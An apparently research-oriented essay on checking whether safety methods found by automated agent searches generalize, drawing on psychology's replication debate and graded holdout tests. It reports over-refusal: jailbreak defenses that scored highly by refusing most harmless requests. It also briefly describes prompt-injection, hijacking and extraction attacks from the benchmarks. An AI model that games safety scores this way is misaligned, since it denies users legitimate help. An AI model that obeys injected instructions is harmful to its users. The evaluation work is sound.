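Before using a benchmark, the team read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were right and that bad responses showed the behavior in question rather than a misunderstanding of the task. When they replaced a benchmark's own judge with another model, they checked that the new judge reproduced the original grades. A far holdout needs the same checks on the new model's responses, because a judge that grades one model's style correctly may grade another's incorrectly.

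A stricter grader can be worse if it fails programs that predict well. Of the 230 programs that passed the hidden tests in *UNSATZ*, 224 contained different terms from the true program, so a grader that required the true formula would have failed nearly all of them. Ji and colleagues also confirmed that each test could be passed. They accepted a simulated system only if its true program, fitted to data an agent could obtain, passed the hidden tests under five new sets of random noise. Researchers can check a safety benchmark in a similar way by submitting answers they know to be good, because the benchmark is broken if those answers fail.

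Technical faults can also look like failures of the method. When Ji and colleagues gave agents the true program for a related system, 9 of the 72 runs ended early because the model provider returned a response the benchmark couldn't use. The researchers repeated the affected studies, whether or not the agents had succeeded, and the number of related systems solved rose only from 9 to 10 out of 36. If they had repeated only the failures, the score could hardly have gone down, and the agents would have had extra chances to succeed by luck.

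## Explaining a failure after the fact: the replication debate in psychology

Psychologists spent much of the 2010s arguing about a similar failure. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 published studies, using the original materials when available. The effects were on average half as large as in the original studies. Of the 97 studies that had originally found an effect, only 36 were followed by a replication that also found one.

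Some psychologists concluded that many of the original findings were false positives, produced by chance and selective reporting. Others thought the effects were real but depended on an unmeasured condition, called a hidden moderator, that was missing from the replication. In a method search, a false positive corresponds to search overfitting, and a hidden moderator corresponds to an unstated precondition.

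### The case for hidden moderators

Some findings depend on time and place. *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can't Prove Anything*, from the National Center for Science Education, quotes an example from the psychologist Jay Van Bavel. A study of whether African Americans find an advertisement for a "color-blind" workplace reassuring or threatening could well get different results in Birmingham, Alabama, in the 1960s and in Atlanta in the 2000s. A study of how people see abstract shapes would probably get the same result in both.

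*The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* describes an experiment on how people sort things into categories, in which even minor changes to the materials altered the strength of the effect. A condition proposed after a failed replication may also have been predictable beforehand. *Replication Requires Psychological Rather than Statistical Hypotheses* discusses a failure to replicate the finding that eye movements help people remember words, and argues that prominent theories in the field would have identified the relevant variables in advance.

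Replicators' choices can also hide a real effect. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) shows that flexibility in designing and analyzing a replication makes it easy to publish a false negative that looks rigorous.

### The case for false positives

Small studies and selective publication can produce the observed decline without any hidden moderator. Psychologists often measure an effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 if there is no effect and 1 or −1 if the relationship is perfect. With 76 participants, r must be at least about 0.23 to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant results, an effect with a true correlation of 0.07 will appear in print as 0.23 or more, and a larger replication will seem to fail.

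The blog Replication Index adds that psychology journals report positive results more than 90% of the time, by common estimates. If small differences between laboratories often eliminated an effect, the original studies should often have failed as well.

A defender of hidden moderators can reply that careful researchers adjust their materials to their own participants before the main study. But this adjustment is a small method search. If someone pilots ten versions of a story on a few students each and keeps the version that works, readers can't tell from the published result whether that version suited those students or just had the luckiest sample.

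*Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* tested the hidden-moderator account by examining whether findings that the original paper had already repeated in a modified form were more likely to replicate independently. If the account is right, they should be, because they have already survived at least some changes in unmeasured conditions. The evidence favored no difference in social psychology and was inconclusive in cognitive psychology. This is only moderate evidence against the account, because a repetition in the original laboratory may share most of that laboratory's hidden conditions.

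### Ratings of context sensitivity

In 2016 Van Bavel and three colleagues tested whether context explained the failures. Psych Brief (2016) recounts in *The replication crisis, context sensitivity, and the Simpson's (Paradox)* that three students rated how much each of the 100 findings was likely to depend on context, and their ratings largely agreed. Findings with higher ratings replicated less often (r = −0.23, p = 0.02). This relationship held after correcting for the original sample size, although the replication's statistical power and how surprising the effect was both predicted replication better.

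A correlation of −0.23 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in replication success. Even that much may have had another cause, as Yoel Inbar argued in *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*. The 100 studies came from two subfields:

| | Cognitive psychology | Social and personality psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 43 | 57 |
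| Replicated | 53% | 28% |
| Rated sensitivity to context | Lower | Higher |
| Correlation between rating and replication | −0.04 | −0.08 |

The overall correlation came almost entirely from the difference between the subfields. Van Bavel's team had checked whether the relationship differed between them and found that it did not, but Inbar explains that this check can't detect the problem. For example, people with beards are taller on average because men are taller than women and more often have beards. If beards had no relationship to height among men or among women, the relationship would be zero in both groups, so the check would find no difference. When Inbar controlled for subfield directly, the effect of context was no longer significant (p = 0.51).

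Van Bavel replied that subfield is part of what the ratings measure, so controlling for it removes some of the effect under study. Inbar accepts that cognitive findings may replicate more often because they depend less on context. But the subfields differ in other ways too. For example, cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under every condition, which reduces noise.

The correlations within subfields are also imprecise. With 57 and 43 studies, their 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.33 to 0.18 and from −0.34 to 0.26, and both include −0.23. Inbar's analysis therefore removes the evidence for a context effect but does not show that there is none.

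A second critic, Berger, thought the idea of context sensitivity was too vague to test because context can affect a result in so many ways. According to Psych Brief, Berger recommended that researchers predict in advance how an effect will vary and in which direction. Large experiments could then test these predictions.

### One protocol in many places

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 findings with protocols that reviewers had checked in advance. Each protocol was run on about half of the 125 samples, which together included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen findings (54%) replicated.

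If hidden moderators that vary from place to place had caused the other failures, those findings should have replicated in some places and not in others. Instead, the size of an effect depended more on the effect being studied than on the sample or setting. Results varied little between laboratory and online studies, or between Western, wealthy countries and others. *Kinds of Replication* concludes that an effect mostly either appeared or did not, almost regardless of the laboratory. It also cites an analysis of 68 effects from similar projects, in which the variation between laboratories was usually small or zero.

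The larger effects varied somewhat. So context changed the size of some real effects, but it rarely explained why an effect was missing.

*Many Labs 2* could not detect every kind of hidden moderator. It tested each finding with one protocol, so if that protocol left out something essential, the effect would be missing at every site and the results would look the same as those for a false positive.

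### Failed replications with expert revisions

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested whether better protocols would make failed replications succeed. In 11 of the 100 replications from 2015, the original researchers raised concerns about the design before data collection, and the replicators went ahead without resolving them. Only one of the 11 succeeded. Critics of the 2015 project thought the unresolved concerns were a likely reason the other ten failed.

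Ebersole and colleagues were able to repeat ten of these studies. For each, they ran the 2015 protocol again as a control, alongside a revised protocol that addressed the concerns and had passed expert review. Many of the reviewers had done the original research. The 13,955 participants came from 59 sites. Every protocol had at least a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

The revisions made almost no difference on average. They raised r by 0.002 in one analysis (95% interval −0.04 to 0.04) and by 0.014 in another (−0.02 to 0.05). The median effect was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 under the 2015 protocols and 0.05 under the revised ones. The table gives the three findings whose effects rose most with revision and the one whose effect fell most.

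| Finding | What the revision changed | Original r | 2015 protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People make better offers to happy negotiating partners than to angry ones | Left out people who had studied psychology or economics, and kept participants apart | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| People are readier to reconcile when their psychological needs are restored | Used a story that students could relate to | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
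| Goals of action or inaction affect later behavior | Tested students in a laboratory instead of online workers | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Asking people to respond without bias weakens the link between their implicit and explicit racial attitudes | Tested Americans in English instead of Italians in Italian | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.16 |

Two of the ten revised protocols, those for reconciliation and goals of action, gave a statistically significant effect, and none of the 2015 protocols did. But only the reconciliation study had a significantly larger effect under its revised protocol than under its 2015 protocol, and one such result among ten comparisons could be luck. The largest apparent gain was for negotiation, where just 119 people were tested under the revised protocol.

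Outsiders could not predict the results either. Thirty-one researchers bet on which protocols would succeed, and the resulting market prices had almost no correlation with the outcomes (r = 0.07).

This is strong evidence against the conditions the experts named, but weaker evidence that the original findings were false, because the experts may have named the wrong conditions. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the studies they chose, whose replications were disputed, may have been unusually unreliable. If an effect doesn't exist, no revision can produce it, so these studies also provide little evidence about how useful expert advice would be for a real effect. Whether or not the effects exist, nobody knew how to produce them reliably.

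### Lakatos's polyhedra

A psychologist who blames a hidden moderator is changing a general claim to save it from a counterexample. Some ways of doing this add more knowledge than others. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, compared them in an imaginary classroom discussion about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The students have noticed that for every polyhedron they have tried,

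V − E + F = 2

V is the number of vertices (corners), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Their teacher offers a proof. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat, which leaves a network with one face fewer, so V − E + F should be 1. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Then remove the triangles one at a time, in an order that keeps the total unchanged, until a single triangle is left. It has three vertices, three edges and one face, so the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

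The students then consider two counterexamples. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame with mitered corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One student wants to abandon the conjecture, which is roughly what psychologists do when they call a finding a false positive, but others try to save it.

**Monster-barring** excludes a counterexample by redefinition. One student declares that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra. He then changes the definition again to rule out the picture frame. A classmate asks why he doesn't define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. Nothing could then refute the conjecture, but it would no longer be a claim about shapes. A psychologist who refuses to call any failed study a true replication is doing the same thing.

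**Exception-barring** means accepting the counterexamples and restricting the claim to exclude them. A student first excludes polyhedra with cavities or tunnels, but two tetrahedra joined along an edge give 3 instead of 2, so he has to add another exclusion. He then restricts the claim to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes, because he thinks they are safe. The formula does hold for them, so this adds some knowledge. But the restriction leaves out many shapes for which the formula works, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2), and it doesn't explain why the formula fails for others.

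**Lemma-incorporation** means finding the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and making that step a condition of the theorem. The picture frame breaks the stretching step because it won't lie flat after a face is removed. The teacher therefore limits the theorem to polyhedra that can be flattened in this way.

A student immediately refutes this version with a small cube on top of a larger one. This solid can be flattened, but it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The larger cube's top face is now a ring around the smaller cube, and a single line from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two. Drawing that line adds an edge without adding a face, so the diagonal step fails. The teacher adds a second condition, that every diagonal must divide a face in two.

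This response adds the most knowledge. The amended theorem covers the L-shaped block as well as convex shapes, and it explains why the picture frame and the stacked cubes fail. People can also use it to see what to check in a new shape.

### A condition named after the failure

Someone defending the second April method, which worked on math and failed on code, could give any of these responses. They could say that judging code was never a proper test of learning from a weak teacher (monster-barring). They could claim only that the method works on chat and math (exception-barring). Or they could point out that the method relies on the strong model's unaided predictions, which were much weaker on code, and make good predictions a condition of the claim.

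The last response is the best because it identifies the step that probably failed. Lakatos's students could check an amended theorem against a proof, but a safety method has no proof, so the amended claim is only a hypothesis until someone tests it in a new setting. The next counterexample refuted the first amended theorem, and the specific, plausible conditions that experts named in *Many Labs 5* mostly made no difference.

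Researchers could copy the design of *Many Labs 5*, which ran the disputed setup and the corrected one side by side. For the April method, they could compare two new sets of programming problems that differ mainly in how good the model's unaided predictions are, and write down beforehand how large a difference they expect. If the method fails on both sets, poor predictions do not fully explain the earlier failure.

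Researchers may then think of another condition, but it needs its own test. If each of five wrong explanations has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. A condition stated with the original result is more credible, because nobody could have chosen it to fit the failure.

### Differences between psychology and method searches

Testing a proposed condition takes much less work for a method than for a psychological finding. *Many Labs 5* needed dozens of laboratories to test revisions to ten studies, while a training run in the August search took about half an hour on one GPU. AI researchers can also reload the same model and data and change one thing at a time, whereas psychologists cannot return to an earlier time and place, such as Birmingham in the 1960s, to rerun a study.

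Machine learning researchers can also see more of what happens between the start of an experiment and its result. They can measure a model's unaided predictions before training, or remove one part of a method and run it again. Psychologists usually have to ask participants whether a manipulation worked, and the answers may not explain much. In the reconciliation study, participants' answers suggested that the manipulation had worked under both protocols, although only the revised one produced a significant effect.

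The finding that laboratories hardly mattered may not apply here either. The top April method did only half as well on code as on math with the same two models, so its performance depends on the task. A scope limit is therefore a more plausible explanation for a method's failure than a hidden moderator was for most of the failures in *Many Labs 2*.

Being able to run many experiments easily also makes it easier to find a false explanation. An AI agent that tested hundreds of possible conditions against past failures would be using those failures as a development set, so the condition it chose would need to predict results in settings the agent had not used.

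## Holdouts at graded distances

A far holdout usually differs from the development set in several ways. If a method developed on short trivia questions with a small Qwen model fails in long medical conversations with a Llama model, the cause could be the subject, the format or the model. Graded-distance holdouts separate these changes across a series of tests, so researchers can see where the gain disappears.

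### Building the series

Suppose a search has found a way to make a 2-billion-parameter model less sycophantic when it answers trivia questions. Researchers could then run six tests.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples | Trivia questions set aside at random before the search |
| New dataset | Trivia questions from a different publisher |
| New format | The user disagrees over several turns instead of once |
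| New model size | A 4-billion-parameter model from the same family |
| New model family | Another company's model with about 2 billion parameters |
| New type of task | The model reviews a user's computer program |

The fresh samples serve as the reference for the other five tests, because the development score is probably inflated. If a method scores 60 on the development set, 52 on fresh samples and 50 in a new format, the new format lowered its score by only 2 points.

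Each of the other tests should, as far as possible, change one thing and keep the rest as it was in the search. Many companies release the same model in several sizes, so researchers can change the size and little else. But model families differ in their training data, later training and the way they mark turns in a conversation, so switching families changes several things at once.

Some changes do much more harm together than separately. Suppose a method closes 50% of the headroom on fresh samples, 45% in a new format, 44% on a new family, and 5% when both the format and the family are new. If the separate losses of 5 and 6 points simply added up, the score would be 39%, so the other 34 points of loss come from combining the changes. This could happen if the trained model can recognize a false claim by either of two cues and each change removes one of them.

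Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 tests, including the one with no changes. A team that expects its method to succeed can save effort by starting with a test that combines several changes. In four of the August tests on larger models, Chen and colleagues changed the model family as well as the size. The gains held, but if one had disappeared, they would have needed to test size and family separately to find out why.

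Scores in the series should be relative to a baseline and a ceiling measured for each test. For example, suppose the ceiling is 100 on both the development set and a new dataset, and a method raises a model's score from 40 to 70 on the first and from 80 to 90 on the second. The method closes half the gap to the ceiling both times (30 of 60 points, then 10 of 20), so there is no sign that it works less well on the new dataset, even though the gain in raw points is two thirds smaller.

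### Three profiles

The table below shows made-up results for three methods with the same development score. Each row includes the changes from the rows above and adds one more. The figures are percentages of headroom closed, with a standard error of about 4 points.

| Test | Early drop | Plateau | Steady decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fresh samples | 14 | 58 | 56 |
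| Add a new dataset | 13 | 57 | 47 |
| Add a new format | 15 | 59 | 39 |
| Add a larger model | 12 | 56 | 31 |
| Add a new model family | 14 | 57 | 22 |
| Add a new type of task | 13 | 6 | 13 |

A team that ran only the last test would see three methods that all did badly, with no significant difference between them.

**Early drop.** This method lost 46 points when only the questions changed, which is strong evidence of search overfitting. The other 14 points remained after every later change, so the method probably also contains a small improvement that works widely.

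The rival explanation is that the fresh questions were not really from the same source, as with the replacement images for ImageNet. If the team wrote new questions instead of setting some aside at random, it could test this by running several other methods that nobody tuned on the development set. If their scores drop just as much, the new questions probably differ from the old ones.

**Plateau.** Suppose this method trains the model to keep its first answer unless the user gives a good reason to change it. This helps only if the first answer is usually right. The untrained model's first answers are right at least 80% of the time in every row except the last, where the figure is 41%. The profile therefore supports the view that the method's scope is limited to cases where the model's first answers are usually right.

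But the last row also introduced a new type of task, so bad labels or a badly adapted prompt could have caused the same drop. The team can check by splitting the program reviews by whether the model's first answer was right. If the precondition explains the failure, the method should close about as much headroom as usual where the first answer was right, and have no effect or do harm where it was wrong. Bad labels or a bad prompt would probably worsen the results in both groups.

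**Steady decline.** The method lost only about 4 points on fresh samples, so search overfitting explains little of the decline. The obvious explanation is that the method relied on many features of the development setting, and each change removed a few of them. In that case, no single condition marks where it stops working.

However, a sharp condition can produce the same profile if it applies to individual questions. Suppose the method closes 60% of the headroom when the user contradicts a well-known fact and does nothing otherwise, and both kinds of question start from the same baseline. If 93% of the fresh questions involve such a contradiction, and the share falls to 78%, 65%, 52%, 37% and 22% in the later tests, the expected scores are 56, 47, 39, 31, 22 and 13, which match the table. Researchers could find the boundary by scoring the two kinds of question separately in each test.

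A steady decline might also come from the grading. If an AI judge recognizes good answers less reliably as the conversations get longer and the models become less familiar, the measured gain will shrink even if the real gain doesn't.

### Searches on a single benchmark

In the main August searches, agents optimized several benchmarks at once. To find out whether the variety mattered, Chen and colleagues ran a prompt-injection search that scored methods only on Open Prompt Injection. They then retrained the model with the winning method and tested it on the other benchmarks.

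| Benchmark | Role in this search | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Development set | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | Unseen | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | Unseen | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | Unseen | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark's surface rather than to prompt injection. In their discussion they mention only the two Tensor Trust results, but the accompanying chart also shows a gain on InjecAgent almost as large as the gain on the development set. A method that had learned only the surface of Open Prompt Injection would not have produced this gain, because in InjecAgent the model acts as an agent and uses tools. The gain is also good evidence against search overfitting, since exploiting quirks of one set of questions would not help on a different benchmark.

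The single-benchmark winner would have looked like a complete success if the researchers had tested it only on InjecAgent, the main study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection. So the main search's good result on InjecAgent doesn't show that optimizing several benchmarks helped with prompt injection. The stronger evidence is that the main search also had to improve both Tensor Trust scores, and it closed 79% of the headroom overall.

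The type of attack might explain the pattern. Open Prompt Injection hides an instruction in text the model has to process, and InjecAgent hides one in a tool's output. Tensor Trust collects attacks from an online game in which players try to get past each other's defenses by making the model grant access (hijacking) or reveal a secret (extraction). The method may have taught the model to ignore instructions inside material it is working on, which would not help much against an attacker who addresses it directly. This is a guess made after seeing the results. If it is right, the method should work on instructions hidden in ordinary documents and fail when a user directly attacks a model that has tools.

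Chen and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on jailbreaks. It had three teams of eight agents, and each team optimized for a different benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. The agents proposed 1,188 methods, of which 453 were trained and scored. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

Almost none of this carried over. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three unseen benchmarks, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose on one benchmark and fell on the other two, so the average hides some harm.

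These results show that success on one jailbreak benchmark poorly predicts success on another. The cause is unclear because the researchers did not report scores on fresh questions from the benchmark each team had optimized for.

The jailbreak searches also show how a bad method could look good on a test at any distance. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One rejected method left the model complying with only 6% of harmless requests, where the minimum was 58%. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any set of harmful requests, however unfamiliar, so every test in the series needs to include harmless requests too.

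### More than one direction

The InjecAgent result is a problem for the idea that tests can be placed on a single scale of distance. Chen and colleagues classify InjecAgent as a change of both domain and format, so most people would probably place it farther from Open Prompt Injection than Tensor Trust is. In that order, the scores are 70.9, −11.9, 2.0 and 69.4, which fit none of the three profiles.

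Researchers need to rank the tests by distance before they see the results. If they moved InjecAgent next to the development set afterwards to make the scores fall steadily with distance, they would be using the method's scores to decide which tests are distant, and "the method fails on distant tests" would be true by definition.

Under a stricter definition of distance, one test is farther than another if it makes all the same changes and at least one more. The rows of the constructed table meet this definition because each row keeps the changes from the rows before it. Tensor Trust and InjecAgent can't be ranked this way because each keeps something that the other changes, so a failure on one gives no reason to expect a failure on the other.

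Even when held-out tests are correctly ordered by distance, a method can fail one test and pass a more distant one. Suppose a method fails on a new dataset because the questions are too hard for a small model. The next test uses the same dataset with a larger model that can answer them, so the method works again.

The distance that matters depends on what the method uses, so training a classifier to tell development examples from test examples would not settle how to order the test sets by distance. The classifier could easily recognize InjecAgent by the formatting of its tool outputs, a difference that apparently mattered little to the method. Researchers often don't know what a method uses until they have tested it, so they can run several short series, such as one that changes the format and another that changes the type of attack, and report each separately.

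### A decline without a long search

An effect can weaken on more distant tests even when nobody has searched through many methods. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an example. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's initial training on internet text and its later training in skills such as reasoning. Language models learn from text how AIs are expected to behave, so stories about well-behaved AIs might make a model behave better.

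OpenAI tested this on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 fictional documents in which an AI chooses an aligned action, and another on 230,000 in which an AI chooses a misaligned one. A third copy received neither set. All three then received the same training in math, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

| Tests, from near to far | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from which the documents were developed | Aligned copy clearly best, misaligned copy worst |
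| Multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook | Same order, smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests | Aligned and misaligned copies similar on five |
| Agentic tests | No significant difference on average |

Search overfitting is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI used an existing set of documents by Tice and colleagues and ran each treatment once, so it did not select the best of many attempts. The effect was probably strongest on the first set of questions because the documents covered the same situations.

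The decline looks like a scope limit, but the experiment does not identify which condition sets that limit. The format, subject and scoring method all changed between the multiple-choice questions and the agentic tests. The later training may also have overwhelmed the effect, since scores on all but one of the chat tests improved during that training, whichever documents a copy had read. OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. Some of the differences could be due to chance, since there was only one copy per treatment.

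On all seven chat tests, the aligned and misaligned copies both did at least as well as the copy that had skipped midtraining. The misaligned copy beat the aligned one on a benchmark about concern for human well-being, while the aligned copy did better on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. Without the misaligned copy, OpenAI might have concluded that the benefit of reading about good behavior extended to chat.

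Most of the benefit in chat therefore can't have come from the good choices in the stories. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI alignment at all, in either direction, may have made the subject more salient to the model. A graded series can reveal this kind of mistake if it includes a control treatment that resembles the method but lacks the part that is supposed to work.

### Development settings and unseen settings

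Two benchmarks from 2026 build the separation between development and distant tests into the search itself. Both test AI agents that invent machine-learning methods.

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a program that generates tasks for agents that discover machine learning algorithms. In a typical task, an agent rewrites part of a training program, such as the loss function, and gets scores on several development datasets. DiscoGen creates the code for the test datasets only after the search ends. It also overwrites every file except the parts the agent was meant to change. The agent never learns which datasets the final test will use, so it cannot tune its method to them.

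DiscoGen can use each dataset for development or testing, or leave it out. With d datasets, and at least one in each of the two roles, the number of possible splits is

3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1

Four datasets therefore give 50 splits, so researchers could swap datasets between roles. If a new method does badly on a dataset only when the search has not used it, the dataset is not simply harder than the others.

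Goldie and colleagues did not do this in their main comparison, which used fixed splits. In image classification, for example, agents developed methods on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, and were tested on five others. The researchers reserved slow-running datasets for testing, so the development and test sets differed in more than whether the agents had seen them.

They compared three openly available models with standard human-designed algorithms, using Elo ratings. As in chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. The published ratings imply these win rates for the standard algorithms:

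| Opponent | Development datasets | Test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 70% |
| Devstral2 | 74% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80% | 77% |

Goldie and colleagues see the standard algorithms' improved position on the test datasets as a sign of overfitting. The evidence is weak, because the shifts are small and one goes the other way. Elo ratings also reflect which algorithm won but not by how much, so they can't show what share of a gain carried over to the test datasets.

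Agents often wrote code only for data with the same dimensions as the development datasets, so it did not run on datasets with different dimensions. This is closer to faulty transfer than to a limit of the algorithm, because a programmer could fix the code without changing the idea behind it.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the instructions for a DeepSeek agent 30 times, based on the agent's results on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. Performance on test datasets rose with the number of tasks. By their ratings, the instructions developed on 30 tasks would beat those developed on one task 64% of the time on new tasks in familiar fields, and 56% of the time in four fields that the revision process had never used. The second advantage is small enough to be due to chance, but both fit the idea that variety during development helps a method transfer. Scores on the development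 datasets showed no such trend, so they would not have revealed the benefit.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks, each of which tests a new method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. It scores each result against human-designed methods, giving the worst of these 0 and the best 0.5. For example, if the worst has an accuracy of 60%, the best has 80% and the maximum is 100%, a new method with 90% gets 0.75. This scale makes it easier to recognize a setting that is hard for everyone, because the best human method still gets 0.5 there.

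Like the August study, MLS-Bench combines scores with a geometric mean, so failing in one setting pulls down the total.

In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues let agents test a method at most three times before submitting it. They labeled one setting in each task as out of distribution. For most models, the gap between this setting and the others shrank from the first attempt to the final one, which suggests that the improvements transferred. But Lyu and colleagues mention hiding a setting from the agents only when they describe their longer searches. If the agents could see their scores on the out-of-distribution setting during the main experiments, they may have improved the method for that setting too.

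The longer searches used two systems, with one of the three settings hidden. OpenEvolve keeps a population of programs and has a language model mutate the better ones. TTT-Discover trains the language model itself on the results of its experiments. With both, scores on the visible settings held steady or rose while scores on the hidden setting fell.

Lyu and colleagues call this overfitting, but limited scope could produce the same result. One of their OpenEvolve tasks is to classify the points in a network using information about their neighbors. Averaging the neighbors' features helps in networks where neighbors usually belong to the same class, such as papers linked by citations, but hurts where they usually belong to different classes. A search that saw only citation networks could find a method that works on any citation network and fails on the other kind, without fitting quirks of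 its data. Testing the method on fresh data from the settings the search saw would distinguish the two explanations.

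## Tracking distant scores during a search

When the winner of a search fails a distant test, an earlier candidate might have passed it. Researchers can check by running the same test on the earlier candidates. The results also show whether the distant score ever rose along with the development score, which helps explain the failure.

### Recording the scores

The searcher saves every candidate in a form that someone else can run. A separate program scores the candidates on the far holdout and hides the results from the searcher. After the search, researchers plot both scores against the number of candidates tried.

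Tracking distant scores takes little extra work if the far holdout changes only the questions, because researchers can reuse the trained models. If it changes the model, they have to train the new model with each method. For a typical August search, with about 150 methods and half an hour of training for each, that would take 75 GPU-hours. They can avoid most of this training by scoring only the record-setters, the candidates with the best development score so far. If 150 scores came in random order, fewer than six would be records on average. There are more records when the search is improving, but Bertran and colleagues counted only 41 in total across eight datasets, in searches of up to several hundred steps.

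At each point, the plot should show the far score of the latest method to set a record, because the search would have reported that method if it had stopped there. The running maximum of the far score is less useful because it can't show a decline. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does plot the running maximum of the hidden score, but it studies how quickly agents find good solutions.

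Noise can make far scores seem to peak and then fall even when the methods are equally good. Suppose a search sets six records, all six methods are equally good on the far holdout, and each far score has an independent standard error of 3.5 points (about right for 200 questions). The highest of the six scores will be 4.4 points above the last on average.

### Four patterns

A method's gain can be divided into three parts, and each test detects some of them:

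development gain = general part + source part + accidental part

near-holdout gain = general part + source part

far-holdout gain = general part

The general part of an improvement carries over to the far setting. The source part holds on new data from the development source but not in the far setting. The accidental part is search overfitting. Real methods are more complicated, because a change that helps at the source can hurt performance elsewhere.

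The table gives invented gains, in points, for four searches with the same development scores.

| Candidates tried | Development gain | Far gain keeps rising | Far gain rises, then falls | Far gain rises, then levels off | Far gain never moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 50 | 35 | 27 | 26 | 25 | −1 |
| 100 | 50 | 38 | 17 | 26 | 0 |
| 150 | 60 | 46 | 5 | 25 | 1 |

If the far score keeps rising, most of the improvements carry over, and there is little sign of search overfitting or a scope limit. In the ordinary searches by Bertran and colleagues, validation and holdout scores rose together on all eight datasets, though these were near holdouts. If the final far score is still lower than the team hoped, a longer search might be enough.

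If the far score rises and then falls, the early changes helped on both the development set and the distant test, while the later ones helped on the development set but hurt on the distant test. The team should probably go back to an earlier candidate. A near holdout can help explain the fall. If the near score also falls, the later changes fitted chance features of the development set. If it keeps rising, they improved the method on data from the same source as the development set but made it worse elsewhere.

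*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) measures such a fall as overtuning, the difference in test error between the search's current choice and the best choice it had made up to then. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement the search had achieved. In the table, the far gain peaks at 26 points and ends at 5, so the search lost 21 of its 26 points, a relative overtuning of 81%. A figure above 100% would mean the search ended with a worse method than it started with. According to Bertran and colleagues, a large reanalysis of tuning runs found that overtuning is common and usually mild, but sometimes severe enough that the chosen method is worse than the default.

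AI researchers knew this pattern before agents ran their searches. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. They used one large reward model as the true judge and trained smaller proxies on its ratings. When they selected answers by a proxy's score, that score kept rising as they selected harder, but the true score rose and then fell. For choosing the best of n answers, the true gain followed

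true gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The true gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance.

Unreliable scoring during the search can also cause a rise and fall. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced this pattern in data-science contests by letting agents report their own scores on changing splits of the data. A mediocre candidate could then take the lead through a lucky split or a bug, and later candidates would build on it. The agents' average percentile rank on the test data was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With fixed splits and outside scoring, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. In this second setup, choosing the final entry by the labels that guided the search worked better as the search went on, and did almost as well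 as choosing by labels the search had never used. If the agents had been memorizing the guiding labels, choosing by them should have worked less and less well.

A distant score that rises and then levels off suggests that the search stopped finding changes that carry over, and that its later gains came from the source part or the accidental part. Alternatively, the distant test may have had no room left for improvement.

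### When the distant score never moves

If the far score never moves during a search, the search may have overfitted from the start, or the method it found may have limited scope. Suppose two searches each gain 60 points in development and nothing on the far holdout. The first found a method that needs a model with good unaided guesses, and the model in the far setting guesses badly. The second only fitted its 200 development questions. The far score measures only the part of the gain that carries over to the far setting, which is zero in both searches. Adding more far questions would measure that zero more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

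Fresh data from the development source would separate them. The first search's candidates would gain nearly 60 points there, and the second's almost nothing.

A rising near score still doesn't prove that poor guesses caused the far failure, since the far test may be broken. If poor guesses did cause it, and researchers repeat the far test with a model that guesses well, the saved candidates that the search found later should generally score higher than the earlier ones.

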